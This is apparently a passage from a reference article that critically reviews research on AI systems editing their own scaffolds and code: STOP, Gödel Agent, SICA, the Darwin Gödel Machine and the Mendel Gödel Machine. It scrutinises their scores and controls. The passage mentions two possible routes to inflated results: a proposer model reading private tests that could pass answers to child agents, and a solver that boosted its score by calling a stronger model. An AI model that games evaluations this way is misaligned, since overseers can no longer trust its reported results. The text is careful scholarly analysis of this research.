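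The architecture result had already appeared in an earlier paper by the same group, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, which reported the same 1,773 experiments and an identical results table under the name ASI-Arch. The two papers give different figures for how much text the largest networks trained on, 15 billion tokens in the ASI-Arch paper and 100 billion in the ASI-Evolve paper.

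The ASI-Arch paper also reports speed and memory use. In training, DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens per second, while the five finalists processed between 3,426 and 4,168 and needed roughly one and a half to two times as much memory. In the time it takes to train a finalist, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text (this reference's own arithmetic). As with the growing classifiers of 2022, part of these networks' lead may come from extra computation.

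In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues controlled for this in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, background notes from different disciplines and had them propose networks for 80 rounds. Every network received the same total amount of training computation, so designs that needed more computation to process the same text were trained on less of it. The team also rejected any design whose training step took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. The best design still beat GDN2, a recent human-designed network, in every category of test at 1.3 billion weights. This is much better evidence that language models can find better architectures, and not just ones that use more computation.

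### Data, learning algorithms and human help

ASI-Evolve's data experiment produced a larger gain. The system wrote rules for cleaning a collection of academic web text, for example by removing leftover web-page code and duplicates. A language model scored the rules on small samples. Xu and colleagues then trained networks with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of either raw or cleaned text. The average score over 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17 with raw text to 44.13 with cleaned text. The average for DCLM, the best of the human-curated datasets, was 42.42.

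Four multiple-choice tests account for about 3.5 points of the 3.96-point gain, by this reference's own arithmetic. The network trained on raw text scored barely above chance, with 27.49 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 20.31 on CSQA, where guessing gives 20%. The network trained on cleaner data scored 46.13 and 39.12. The cleaner data may have taught it more facts or helped it learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, and the averages aren't enough to tell which. Several other scores fell slightly.

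For learning algorithms, the baseline was GRPO, which has a model write several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 300 rounds, ten variants beat GRPO on a small model, and three of them gave statistically significant gains on a larger one. The best variant raised the score on one set of competition problems from 67.5 to 80.0 and on OlympiadBench from 45.92 to 50.96. Judging by the pattern of scores, the first set appears to have 40 questions, so the gain there would be only five more correct answers.

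These searches drew many of their ideas from human research. The architecture search began with about 150 entries from 100 research papers, and the algorithm search with ten papers. A language model classified the ideas in all 1,773 architectures and traced 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 successful designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were original. The lead author, Xu Weixian, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that "core ideas are always proposed by humans", as quoted by New Atlas.

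Expert hints and stored prior knowledge can make a search method look more efficient than it is. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a circle-packing puzzle with expert hints in its prompt, and it found the best known packing each time. With minimal hints, it found that packing in one of three runs. ASI-Evolve needed only 17 rounds on the same puzzle, but it had a store of prior knowledge. In the ASI-Evolve paper's own comparison, removing that store slowed early progress but didn't stop later progress.

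Xu and colleagues call the three experiments together a "closed loop for AI self-improvement". The system's database does fill with lessons as it runs, and later proposals draw on them. These lessons probably help the search, since runs without the analyser tended to stall on the circle-packing puzzle. But the models that propose designs (o3 and GPT-4.1 in the original architecture search) keep the same weights throughout, and the search procedure doesn't change either. Closing the loop would mean training a full-size model with the discovered architecture, data and algorithm, using it as the researcher, and checking whether it finds better designs than its predecessor. The largest networks had 3 billion weights in the data experiment and 14 billion in the algorithm experiment, and none of them replaced the models running the search.

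## Can a fixed language model improve the program that runs it?

Starting in 2023, several teams had a large language model edit the program that runs it while keeping the model's weights fixed. This avoided the retraining that Sheng's loop needed. The model could also propose new procedures, instead of new values for four settings as in Sheng's loop.

### An improver that receives its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) argues that because a scaffold is a program, a language model that can improve programs can also try to improve the scaffold that runs it.

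In STOP, an improver is a program with three inputs: another program $s$, a *utility* $u$ that scores programs, and a language model $L$. It returns a rewritten program, $I(u, s, L)$, which should score higher. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first version, the seed improver, by hand. In shortened form it looks like this:

```
def improve(program, utility, model):
    message = "Improve: " + program + utility.code
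    candidates = model(message, copies=n, temperature=0.7)
    return max(candidates, key=utility)
```

The improver sends GPT-4 the same message several times and returns the highest-scoring answer. The answers differ because the model picks its words with some randomness, which a setting called the *temperature* controls. GPT-4 made fewer substantial improvements when the message described the utility in plain English instead of including its code.

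The loop also needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues use the *meta-utility*, the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of tasks, and each task pairs a starting program $s$ with the utility $u$ that scores it. The improver rewrites every starting program, and $\hat{u}$ is the average score of the results.

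The self-modifying step treats the improver as one more program to improve:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Version $t-1$ receives its own code as the program and the meta-utility as the score. It prompts GPT-4 for, say, five rewritten improvers, tries each on the tasks and returns the best. That one becomes version $t$ and runs the next round. During this step, GPT-4's prompt includes only the improver's code and a template of the meta-utility, not the tasks, so GPT-4 can't write the answer to a task into the improver.

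Like Sheng's algorithm as printed, the seed improver returns its best candidate even when that is worse than the program it started from.

The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves other programs, not how well it improves itself. Zelikman and colleagues assume that improvers good at one tend to be good at the other. They also define a score that covers both, using a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$. On heads, the score is the average over tasks. On tails, the program first rewrites itself, and another toss decides how to score the new version. The score therefore also depends on the program's successors, over an average of about $1/\lambda$ uses. It takes more computation, and the experiments use the simpler meta-utility.

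### What the improved improver did

The main task was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some positions in a string of 10 bits and labels the string by whether those positions hold an odd number of ones. About one label in twenty is wrong. A program gets 100 labelled strings and has to predict the correct labels of new ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

Zelikman and colleagues ran the procedure five times and tested each improver on 50 instances the loop had not used. With the seed improver, the resulting programs averaged about 61%. The mean rose in each of the first three rounds, although scores in individual runs sometimes fell. Each round of a run took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

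Researchers believe that noisy parity is intractable for long strings, but there are only 1,024 possible hidden rules for 10 bits. A program can try them all and keep the one that fits the labels best, which would be right almost every time. An improver therefore does well if GPT-4 returns such a program for just one of its requests.

For a test of transfer, Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and gave it five new tasks:

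| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3SAT (finding true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (splitting a network in two across its heaviest links) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
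| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver won on every task, though barely on the assignment problem. Its code, again shortened, shows what had changed:

```
def improve(program, utility, model):
    candidates = []
    for temp in [0.4, 0.7, 1.0]:
        candidates += model(message, copies=n, temperature=temp)
    return max(candidates, key=saved_score)
```

It sends three batches instead of one, each at a different temperature, and stores the scores so that it never tests the same program twice. The full version also has a line meant to adjust the temperatures based on the results, but it has no effect because a Python loop keeps going through the list it started with.

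This improver is useful, but much of its advantage may come from making three times as many attempts. Suppose that on 3SAT an improver either finds a perfect solver or scores zero. The seed's 21.2% would then mean that a batch fails 78.8% of the time, and three batches would succeed with probability $1 - 0.788^3 \approx 51\%$ (this reference's arithmetic). Extra attempts alone would then explain a little over half of the rise to 75.1%. The wider range of temperatures or chance may explain the rest. A fair comparison would give the seed three batches as well.

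The transfer test is still better evidence than the theory in the paper's appendix. Zelikman and colleagues prove that an improver's average score on $n$ randomly drawn tasks is probably close to its expected score on new tasks of the same kind. The margin, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l \ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $l$ is the maximum length of the improver's code and $|\Sigma|$ the number of characters in the alphabet. For 1,500 characters from an alphabet of 100, a margin of 0.1 takes about 690,000 tasks (this reference's own arithmetic). This is a worst case, and far fewer would probably do, but the experiment used five copies of a single task.

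### The strategies GPT-4 proposed

Other runs produced more elaborate improvers. The most common idea was beam search, which keeps a short list of the best programs so far and tries to extend each one. GPT-4 also wrote genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate programs. Many of these changed characters at random, which almost always breaks code, but a few had the language model do the combining and mutating. Other improvers used simulated annealing, which accepts some worse programs early on to escape dead ends and gets stricter as it goes. Some rewrote one function at a time. Not all of these ideas scored well enough for the loop to select them.

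Zelikman and colleagues point out that the beam searches resemble Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. But beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing are textbook methods. GPT-4's contribution was to apply them to language model calls, which is also how people have invented many scaffolds.

The proposals tended to become less inventive over the rounds, and later ones mostly refined an earlier idea, for instance by storing scores or adding a temperature schedule. But in one ten-round run, a new strategy appeared as late as the seventh round, which was to alternate between cautious and exploratory requests.

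Zelikman and colleagues write that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model doesn't change. They also don't believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than the ones experts built by hand.

### Editing the program while it runs

In STOP, the procedure that passes each improver its own code is fixed. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, made that procedure editable as well:

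$$\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

Here $\pi$ is the code that solves tasks, $I$ is the code that makes the improvements, $r$ is the score on a set of validation questions, and $g$ is the goal stated in the prompt. The agent reads its own functions from the running program's memory and replaces them there, a technique called monkey patching. Its main routine ends each step by calling itself, so the next step runs the new code. Despite its name, the agent does not prove anything about its edits.

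Each edit takes effect immediately, and the agent itself, rather than an outer loop, then decides whether to test it, change it again or restore earlier code. The agent can therefore easily damage itself. In 100 trials on a maths test, scores dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 trials finished below the starting score. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed for further edits.

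For the main results, GPT-4o wrote the edits and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran the edited task-solving code. Each subject had six independent cycles of up to 30 steps, with 128 validation questions and 800 test questions (32 and 166 for science). The agent started with step-by-step prompting. On multilingual maths, step-by-step prompting scored 28.0%, the best agent from Hu and colleagues' fixed meta-agent scored 53.4%, and the edited code scored 64.2%. On the other three subjects, the edited code led the meta-agent by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. A full run over the four subjects cost about $15, compared with $300 for the meta-agent.

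The solvers behind these scores are ordinary. The maths solver asks GPT-3.5 for five answers and takes the most common, a published method called self-consistency. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a hand-written version of this method scored only 28.2%, so voting can't be the main reason for the gain. The new prompt also tells the model to verify each step and to answer with a whole number, and either instruction may have helped more than the voting. The science solver also takes a vote among five answers, but it generates them at temperature zero, so they will nearly always agree. The general-knowledge solver includes a worked example made of "Lorem ipsum" filler text.

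Yin and colleagues recommend several published techniques by name in their agent's prompt, so their claim that the framework removes human design assumptions from the search is an overstatement.

A version without restrictions reached 90.6% on the maths test. Most of the improvement came from the agent calling GPT-4o, a stronger model, to answer the questions, so the score is only weak evidence about the scaffold.

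A similar thing happened with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The original code asked a language model for the answer. After six failed attempts to improve it, the agent replaced it with an ordinary program that tries every combination, and accuracy rose to 100%. This was the right engineering decision, but the new code doesn't use the model and can't help it write better edits. In runs that kept the model, the agent never scored higher than Tree of Thoughts, regardless of how it started.

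### A coding agent that edits its whole codebase

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a software agent that can edit its entire Python codebase, including its prompts, its tools, the smaller agents it calls and its overseer. The overseer is a language model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has drifted from its task.

SICA stores every version with its test results. The best version so far reads through these results, picks an improvement and writes it, which can take an hour. The score that decides which version is best combines success with cost and speed:

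$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{time}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{score}}$ is the test score, from 0 to 1, and a timeout halves $U$. With these weights, an agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing gets 0.5 on a task, the same as one that spends $10 and solves it just before the five-minute limit (this reference's own arithmetic).

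The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers helped check that the tasks had clear descriptions and suitable tests. Robeyns and colleagues used a fixed random subset of 50 tasks. Over one run of 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the score rose from 17% to 53%. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for some of the reasoning.

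The rise from 17% to 53% is too large to be chance alone, since the sampling error of a score near 50% on 50 tasks is about 7 points. But 53% is the highest of 16 noisy scores. The round before it scored 27%, and the last seven rounds averaged about 45%. The first three versions averaged 16%, so "from 16% to 45%" would be a more cautious summary (this reference's own arithmetic). These scores all come from the tasks that guided the search, not from held-out tasks. Also, 17% and 53% can't be simple pass rates on 50 tasks, which would always be even percentages. Some tasks may have been left out of the count, or some answers may have earned partial credit.

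The starting agent was also slow. It could change a file only by rewriting all of it, and many tasks ran into the time limit. It soon wrote a tool that changes only the relevant lines. In round 9 it added a tool that parses the code to find where a name is defined, and the SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in that round. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the short time limit probably lowered the initial scores and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing.

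OpenHands, a hand-built scaffold, had already reached the same level with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 53.0% on all 500 tasks. SICA therefore seems to have caught up with good human engineering from a weak start, which is still impressive for a system that wrote its own tools. Its score is now dated, since the best agents solved more than 70% of the benchmark by late 2025, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026).

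Gains elsewhere were small. On 50 competition-style programming questions, the score rose from 65% to 71%, after dropping as low as 54%. Robeyns and colleagues also found it hard to get original ideas from the agent. A poor early idea, such as caching open files, tended to lead to similar poor ideas, so a second run could have gone quite differently.

### How much depends on the frozen model

A weak model can fail at this kind of self-editing. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment 25 times with GPT-3.5. Only three runs (12%) improved by at least 3%, and average performance fell. The model's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some improvers changed random bits of text, which did little harm to a short program but broke the improver's own longer code. Others accidentally returned the original program, which ended all progress. Performance declined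 more slowly with Mixtral, a smaller open model, partly because many of its edits were harmless changes to comments or prompts.

With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on parity, slightly more than GPT-4's 61%, partly because GPT-4 tended to write ambitious programs that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5 could not write a better improver.

A scaffold may add little when the model is already strong. When Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, its average stayed close to its initial 76%. The o3-mini model, to which the agent mostly passed the questions, scored 87% on the maths and 79% on the science on its own. The researchers suspect that the scaffold's extra steps interrupted the model's reasoning.

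Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, compared two more capable models under the same conditions. The starting scaffold was a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. Each model edited this scaffold in twelve separate runs per test, and a simple statistical formula chose which edits to try. These are the average scores on held-out programming exercises:

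| Model and test | Starting scaffold | Best of 96 trial edits | After the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 65.2% |

The search added between 4 and 8 points in every case, and the stronger model didn't clearly gain more. On the harder test, Polyglot, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the unedited scaffold raised the score by 35 points, about five times the gain from the edits. Together with the GPT-3.5 result, this suggests that a model has to be good enough to write working edits, but that beyond this point a better model doesn't necessarily gain more from editing its scaffold.

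That conclusion is tentative, because the scaffold was very simple and the same model both wrote the edits and solved the exercises. A stronger model may write better edits but need them less, and the two effects could cancel out. Yin and colleagues separated the two roles by having GPT-4o write code for GPT-3.5. Repeating the experiment with every pairing of a strong and a weak model would show how much the model's strength matters in each role.

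## Does keeping many versions of an agent produce larger gains?

STOP and SICA build each new version from the best one so far, so progress can stall if that version is hard to improve. Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; released May 2025, paper revised March 2026) to avoid this. It keeps every version that still works, even those that perform poorly, and can build a new version from any of them.

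### One iteration

The archive starts with a single coding agent. Each iteration then tries to add one more:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement to the agent.
3. The parent receives the proposal in the form of a bug report and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The evaluator tests this child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
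5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on two numbers, the agent's score $\alpha$ (from 0 to 1) and the number $n$ of its children that can still edit code. Each agent gets a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The first factor rises steeply as scores approach and pass 50%. The second shrinks as an agent has more children.

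Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.100$. Agent B solves 30% and has no working children, so its weight is $0.119 \times 1 = 0.119$. B therefore has a 54% chance of being the next parent. If neither had any children, A would have an 81% chance. Every agent has some chance of being selected unless it scores 100%.

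OpenAI's o1, rather than the agent itself, reads the logs of the agent's failures. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives. It receives the parent's code, the log, the failed answer, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to propose an improvement that would help on any project. On the Polyglot benchmark, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the loop picks the task for o1 to review at random from those the parent did not solve.

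Since o1 reads the private tests, an edit could in principle pass answers to the child agent. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

Testing happens in stages because it is expensive. A child starts with 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real Python bugs that SICA also used, and gets 50 more if it looks promising. If it solves more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140. On Polyglot, a child that solves more than 40% of the first 10 tasks gets another 50.

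### The gains

The starting agent had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could view or overwrite only whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and solved the SWE-bench tasks, while the cheaper o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. OpenHands, the hand-built scaffold that SICA had also roughly matched, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. The DGM therefore did about as well as a good open-source scaffold, but no better. All 200 tasks come from three projects, and 153 come from the web framework Django. Zhang and colleagues did not report a score on the full set of 500 tasks.

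Zhang and colleagues did run that check on Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full set, it rose from 14.2% (32 exercises) to 30.7% (69 exercises). If the agents solved the same exercises among the 50 in both evaluations, their score on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%. The gain on these mostly unused tasks was about 14 points, compared with 24 on the tasks used for selection. The score still doubled on the mostly unused tasks, and the researchers rightly put the full-benchmark figures in their abstract.

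### What the agents changed

The edits are ones a programmer would make after watching the agent struggle. One let the agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Another replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps a single piece of text for another and fails if the original text is missing or appears more than once. SICA had built a similar tool for itself.

Other edits changed the agent's procedure. An early one added a check on the finished answer. If the agent has changed nothing, or only test files, it starts again, up to three attempts in all. Later versions of the agent write several solutions and use a language model to pick the best, or consider notes on earlier attempts.

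Checking for test files is a general idea, but the code for this check shows how an edit can fit the tasks at hand. It classifies a file as a test if the path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. That works for Django and Sphinx, the two projects behind the first 60 tasks, because both keep their tests in a top-level `tests/` folder. Astropy, the third project, keeps its tests in folders beside the code, so the check would misclassify most of them as ordinary source files.

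### Do the edits work elsewhere?

Zhang and colleagues moved the best agents to other models and to the other benchmark, without further edits:

| Agent from the search on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
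| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | as in the Polyglot search | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | as in the SWE-bench search | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search transfers well to another model and another benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, but it solved three times as many tasks in the improved one. This is good evidence that the edits removed a real obstacle and did not just suit one model. The agent also did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent selected on that benchmark.

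The agent from the Polyglot search gained only a little over one point with either Claude model, which is three exercises out of 225 and well within chance. This is weak evidence that the improvements generalise across models, although Zhang and colleagues cite these results, too, in support of that claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher in the starting scaffold (32.0%) than o3-mini did in the best scaffold the search found (30.7%). The search probably fixed problems that o3-mini had with the starting scaffold and Claude did not.

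In a further test, the search used only Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did about as well in other languages as an agent from a search that used all the languages, and clearly better than both the starting agent and Aider, a popular hand-built coding agent.

### What the controls isolate

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. These are the best scores, with Polyglot on the 50 search tasks:

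| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, but always edit the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The control without an archive gained almost nothing, but the missing archive may not be the only reason. The control also removes a more basic step that almost every search includes, rejecting a new version that is worse than its parent. It continues from the latest working version regardless, so one bad edit hampers every later version.

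A better test of the archive is to compare the full system with a version that always edits the best agent so far, which Zhang and colleagues call DGM Greedy. The full system scores 27 points higher on SWE-bench than the version with no archive, and DGM Greedy achieves 16.7 of those points. On Polyglot, it achieves 16 of 24. Most of the archive's apparent benefit therefore comes from not building on failures. Branching from weaker agents adds about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The 8 points on Polyglot amount to four exercises.

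Those remaining points could come from building on weaker versions or from being less misled by noisy scores. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, argues in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some weaker ancestors were "instrumental" in later breakthroughs. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors do include two versions that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. But an agent with a true success rate of 40% would typically vary by about 6 points either way on 60 tasks, so a weak-looking ancestor may have been no worse than its parent. A greedy search tends to pick the version with the luckiest score and keep editing it. Spreading the edits over several parents protects against this, even if no weak version ever led to a better one.

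The control that tests self-modification keeps the archive but has the starting agent make every edit, so the agents get better at solving tasks while the program that edits them stays the same. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of 24 on Polyglot, so more than half of the gain didn't require self-modification. The remaining gain is the DGM's main evidence that agents that are better at solving tasks are also better at editing agents.

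The full DGM may have done better than this control partly because it had more working children to choose from, whether or not its edits were any cleverer. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of its children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the control, or about 41 children against 26 over 80 iterations. A parent that can replace a single line is less likely to break a file than one that has to rewrite the whole file. Producing more working children would be a real recursive gain, but like the gain that DeepPhoenix could have made from fewer crashes, it ends once every child works.

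### One run per control

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the DGM "significantly outperforms" its controls, but they report neither a significance test nor a spread for the controls. Their released logs contain one run per condition on each benchmark, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, and the log of the Polyglot run without an archive covers only 20 attempts.

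If the SWE-bench scores of 39.0% and 50.0% both refer to 200 tasks, the two agents solved 78 and 100 tasks, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. On Polyglot, they solved 14 and 19 of 50 tasks, a difference that would arise by chance about 30% of the time. These rough estimates ignore that each agent was the best of many, and that a second search could have produced quite different agents.

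Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 50 tasks, the only three scores that fit are 38%, 42% and 42%, so the published 38.0% was apparently the lowest of the three. If searches with the starting agent as editor vary as little, their score of 28% is clearly worse, but a single run can't show how much they vary. Two more runs of each control on Polyglot would have cost little compared with the main experiment, since testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot and $350 on SWE-bench.

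The budgets also differed. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two main controls cost about $10,000. All three ran for 80 iterations, so the extra money probably went mostly to testing the additional working children. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls, and they report that gains tapered off quickly in the control where the starting agent made all the edits. They may be right, but with an equal budget that control could have run for about twice as long.

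The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* concluded that the cost would limit practical use until models became much more efficient. For a one-off search, $22,000 is not much, since it would buy only a few weeks of an experienced engineer's time. But the result only matched a scaffold that was already free to download.

### What stayed fixed

The DGM changed only the agent's scaffold. The weights of Claude and o3-mini stayed the same, and so did the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite a model's training script or let the tasks change along with the agents, but they tried neither.

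The outer loop also stayed fixed, including the rules for choosing parents and admitting children, as did the step in which o1 reads the logs and decides what to improve. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up that makes this step editable, describes it as handcrafted for coding benchmarks. The prompt for the step includes a lot of human advice, such as keeping tools general and avoiding endless loops. The Polyglot version also warns against two settings in the description of a tool, presumably because they had caused problems for earlier agents. The agent therefore gets better at carrying out changes that o1 chooses with hints from people.

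### Comparing versions to guide the edits

In the DGM, the archive supplies parents and nothing else. Each proposal comes from one agent's failure on one task, although the archive also records how dozens of relatives handled the same task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, released in August, use those records. Their system has three ways to prepare an edit:

- *Clonal mutation* works from one failure, as in the DGM.
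- *Reaction-norm mutation* compares the same agent's attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness they share.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* compares two agents from different branches on the same task. If one succeeded, the other tries to adopt whatever made the difference. It doesn't copy any code.

The second and third kinds each account for 45% of edits when all three are possible.

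In a simplified model, Liu and colleagues calculate why comparison should help. Suppose an agent has $L = 100$ features that can be right or wrong, and each task needs $k = 5$ of them to be right. If one feature is to blame for a failure, there are five suspects, and a random guess is right 20% of the time. If two tasks fail because of the same feature, only the features that both tasks need remain under suspicion. On average there are

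$$1 + \frac{(k-1)^2}{L-1} = 1 + \frac{16}{99} \approx 1.16$$

of them, so a guess is right at least 86% of the time. The catch is the assumption that both failures have the same cause. If they don't, the comparison points at the wrong features or at none, and the model that writes the edits has no sure way to tell.

In one case, agents in two branches failed an exercise about queens on a chessboard. A descendant in one branch learned to treat tests as exact specifications, down to the wording of error messages, and solved it. An agent from the other branch then compared its failed attempt with the successful one, and its child solved the exercise too.

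All the main results use one frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run on a single server. The control is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the success of their descendants and edits from one failure at a time. Both systems made 24 edits and ran 200 tests, where a test means one agent attempting one task:

| Tasks | Starting agent | Control | Mendel Gödel Machine |
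|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (subset) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

End scores often appear without their starting points, which makes the 78.3% easy to misread. Darzi and colleagues, for instance, list it close to the DGM's 50.0% in a survey of related work. Most of the difference between the two scores comes from the model, since Qwen3.6 already solved 68.3% in the starting scaffold, more than the DGM's agents reached after 80 iterations. The search added 10 points, or six tasks out of 60, and beat the control by three tasks. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The paper also gives two different final scores in an appendix, 61.7% in the text, which would be a drop from the start, and 78.3% in the table beside it.

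The Polyglot gain is far too large to be luck. The subset seems to contain 59 tasks, because the DGM's lists repeat one exercise, and the percentages correspond to 30, 46 and 55 solved tasks. The 93.3% that Liu and colleagues highlight is a separate figure for all 225 exercises, of which the final agent solved 210. They compare it with the 50.8% from the subset and give no starting score for the full set. This probably matters little, since the DGM's starting agent scored almost the same on both. If the final agent solved the same 55 subset exercises in the full run, it also solved 155 of the other 166, or 93%, so its score, unlike the DGM's, did not fall on new tasks.

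It is less clear what the agent learned. Liu and colleagues say that the agents had no access to private tests during the search, yet the main skill they describe is reading tests carefully. These are presumably the tests that come with the exercise. They also warn that the model's training data may have included public benchmark material.

The agent from the Polyglot search improved on two harder benchmarks, with 60 tasks each, going from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The scores of the control's agent barely changed on either. The agent from the SWE-bench search also raised the score of a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 45.0% to 75.0%. The control's agent raised it to 70.0%, so most of that gain did not depend on comparing versions.

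Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in code but is weaker at reasoning. It finished at only 41.7% on SWE-bench, and they conclude that self-improvement depends more on diagnosing failures than on coding skill. But it had started at 33.3%, so it solved five more tasks by the end, compared with six more for the smaller model. Almost all of the difference in final scores existed before the search began.

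To find out which kind of comparison mattered, Liu and colleagues repeated the Polyglot search with each one removed in turn. The score was 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization, compared with 77.9% for the control, which has neither. Reaction-norm mutation alone thus seems to lower the score by 3 points and hybridization alone to raise it by 2, while the two together raise it by 15. They may depend on each other in some way that the simplified model doesn't capture. It is at least as likely that single runs of such a search differ by several points by chance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

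## Do these systems get better at improving themselves?

The gains in the last section were all in *task skill*, the share of problems that an agent solves. Recursive self-improvement also requires gains in *improvement skill*, the ability to turn an agent into a better one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that the two rise together. If they don't, a search that favours high-scoring agents may keep building on ones that are poor at making improvements.

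### When the better performer is the worse parent

Suppose a search has produced this invented family of agents and tested each one on 20 tasks:

```
start         8 of 20
├── A        10 of 20
│   ├── A1    9 of 20
│   └── A2    8 of 20
└── B         8 of 20
    ├── B1   11 of 20
    └── B2   12 of 20
```

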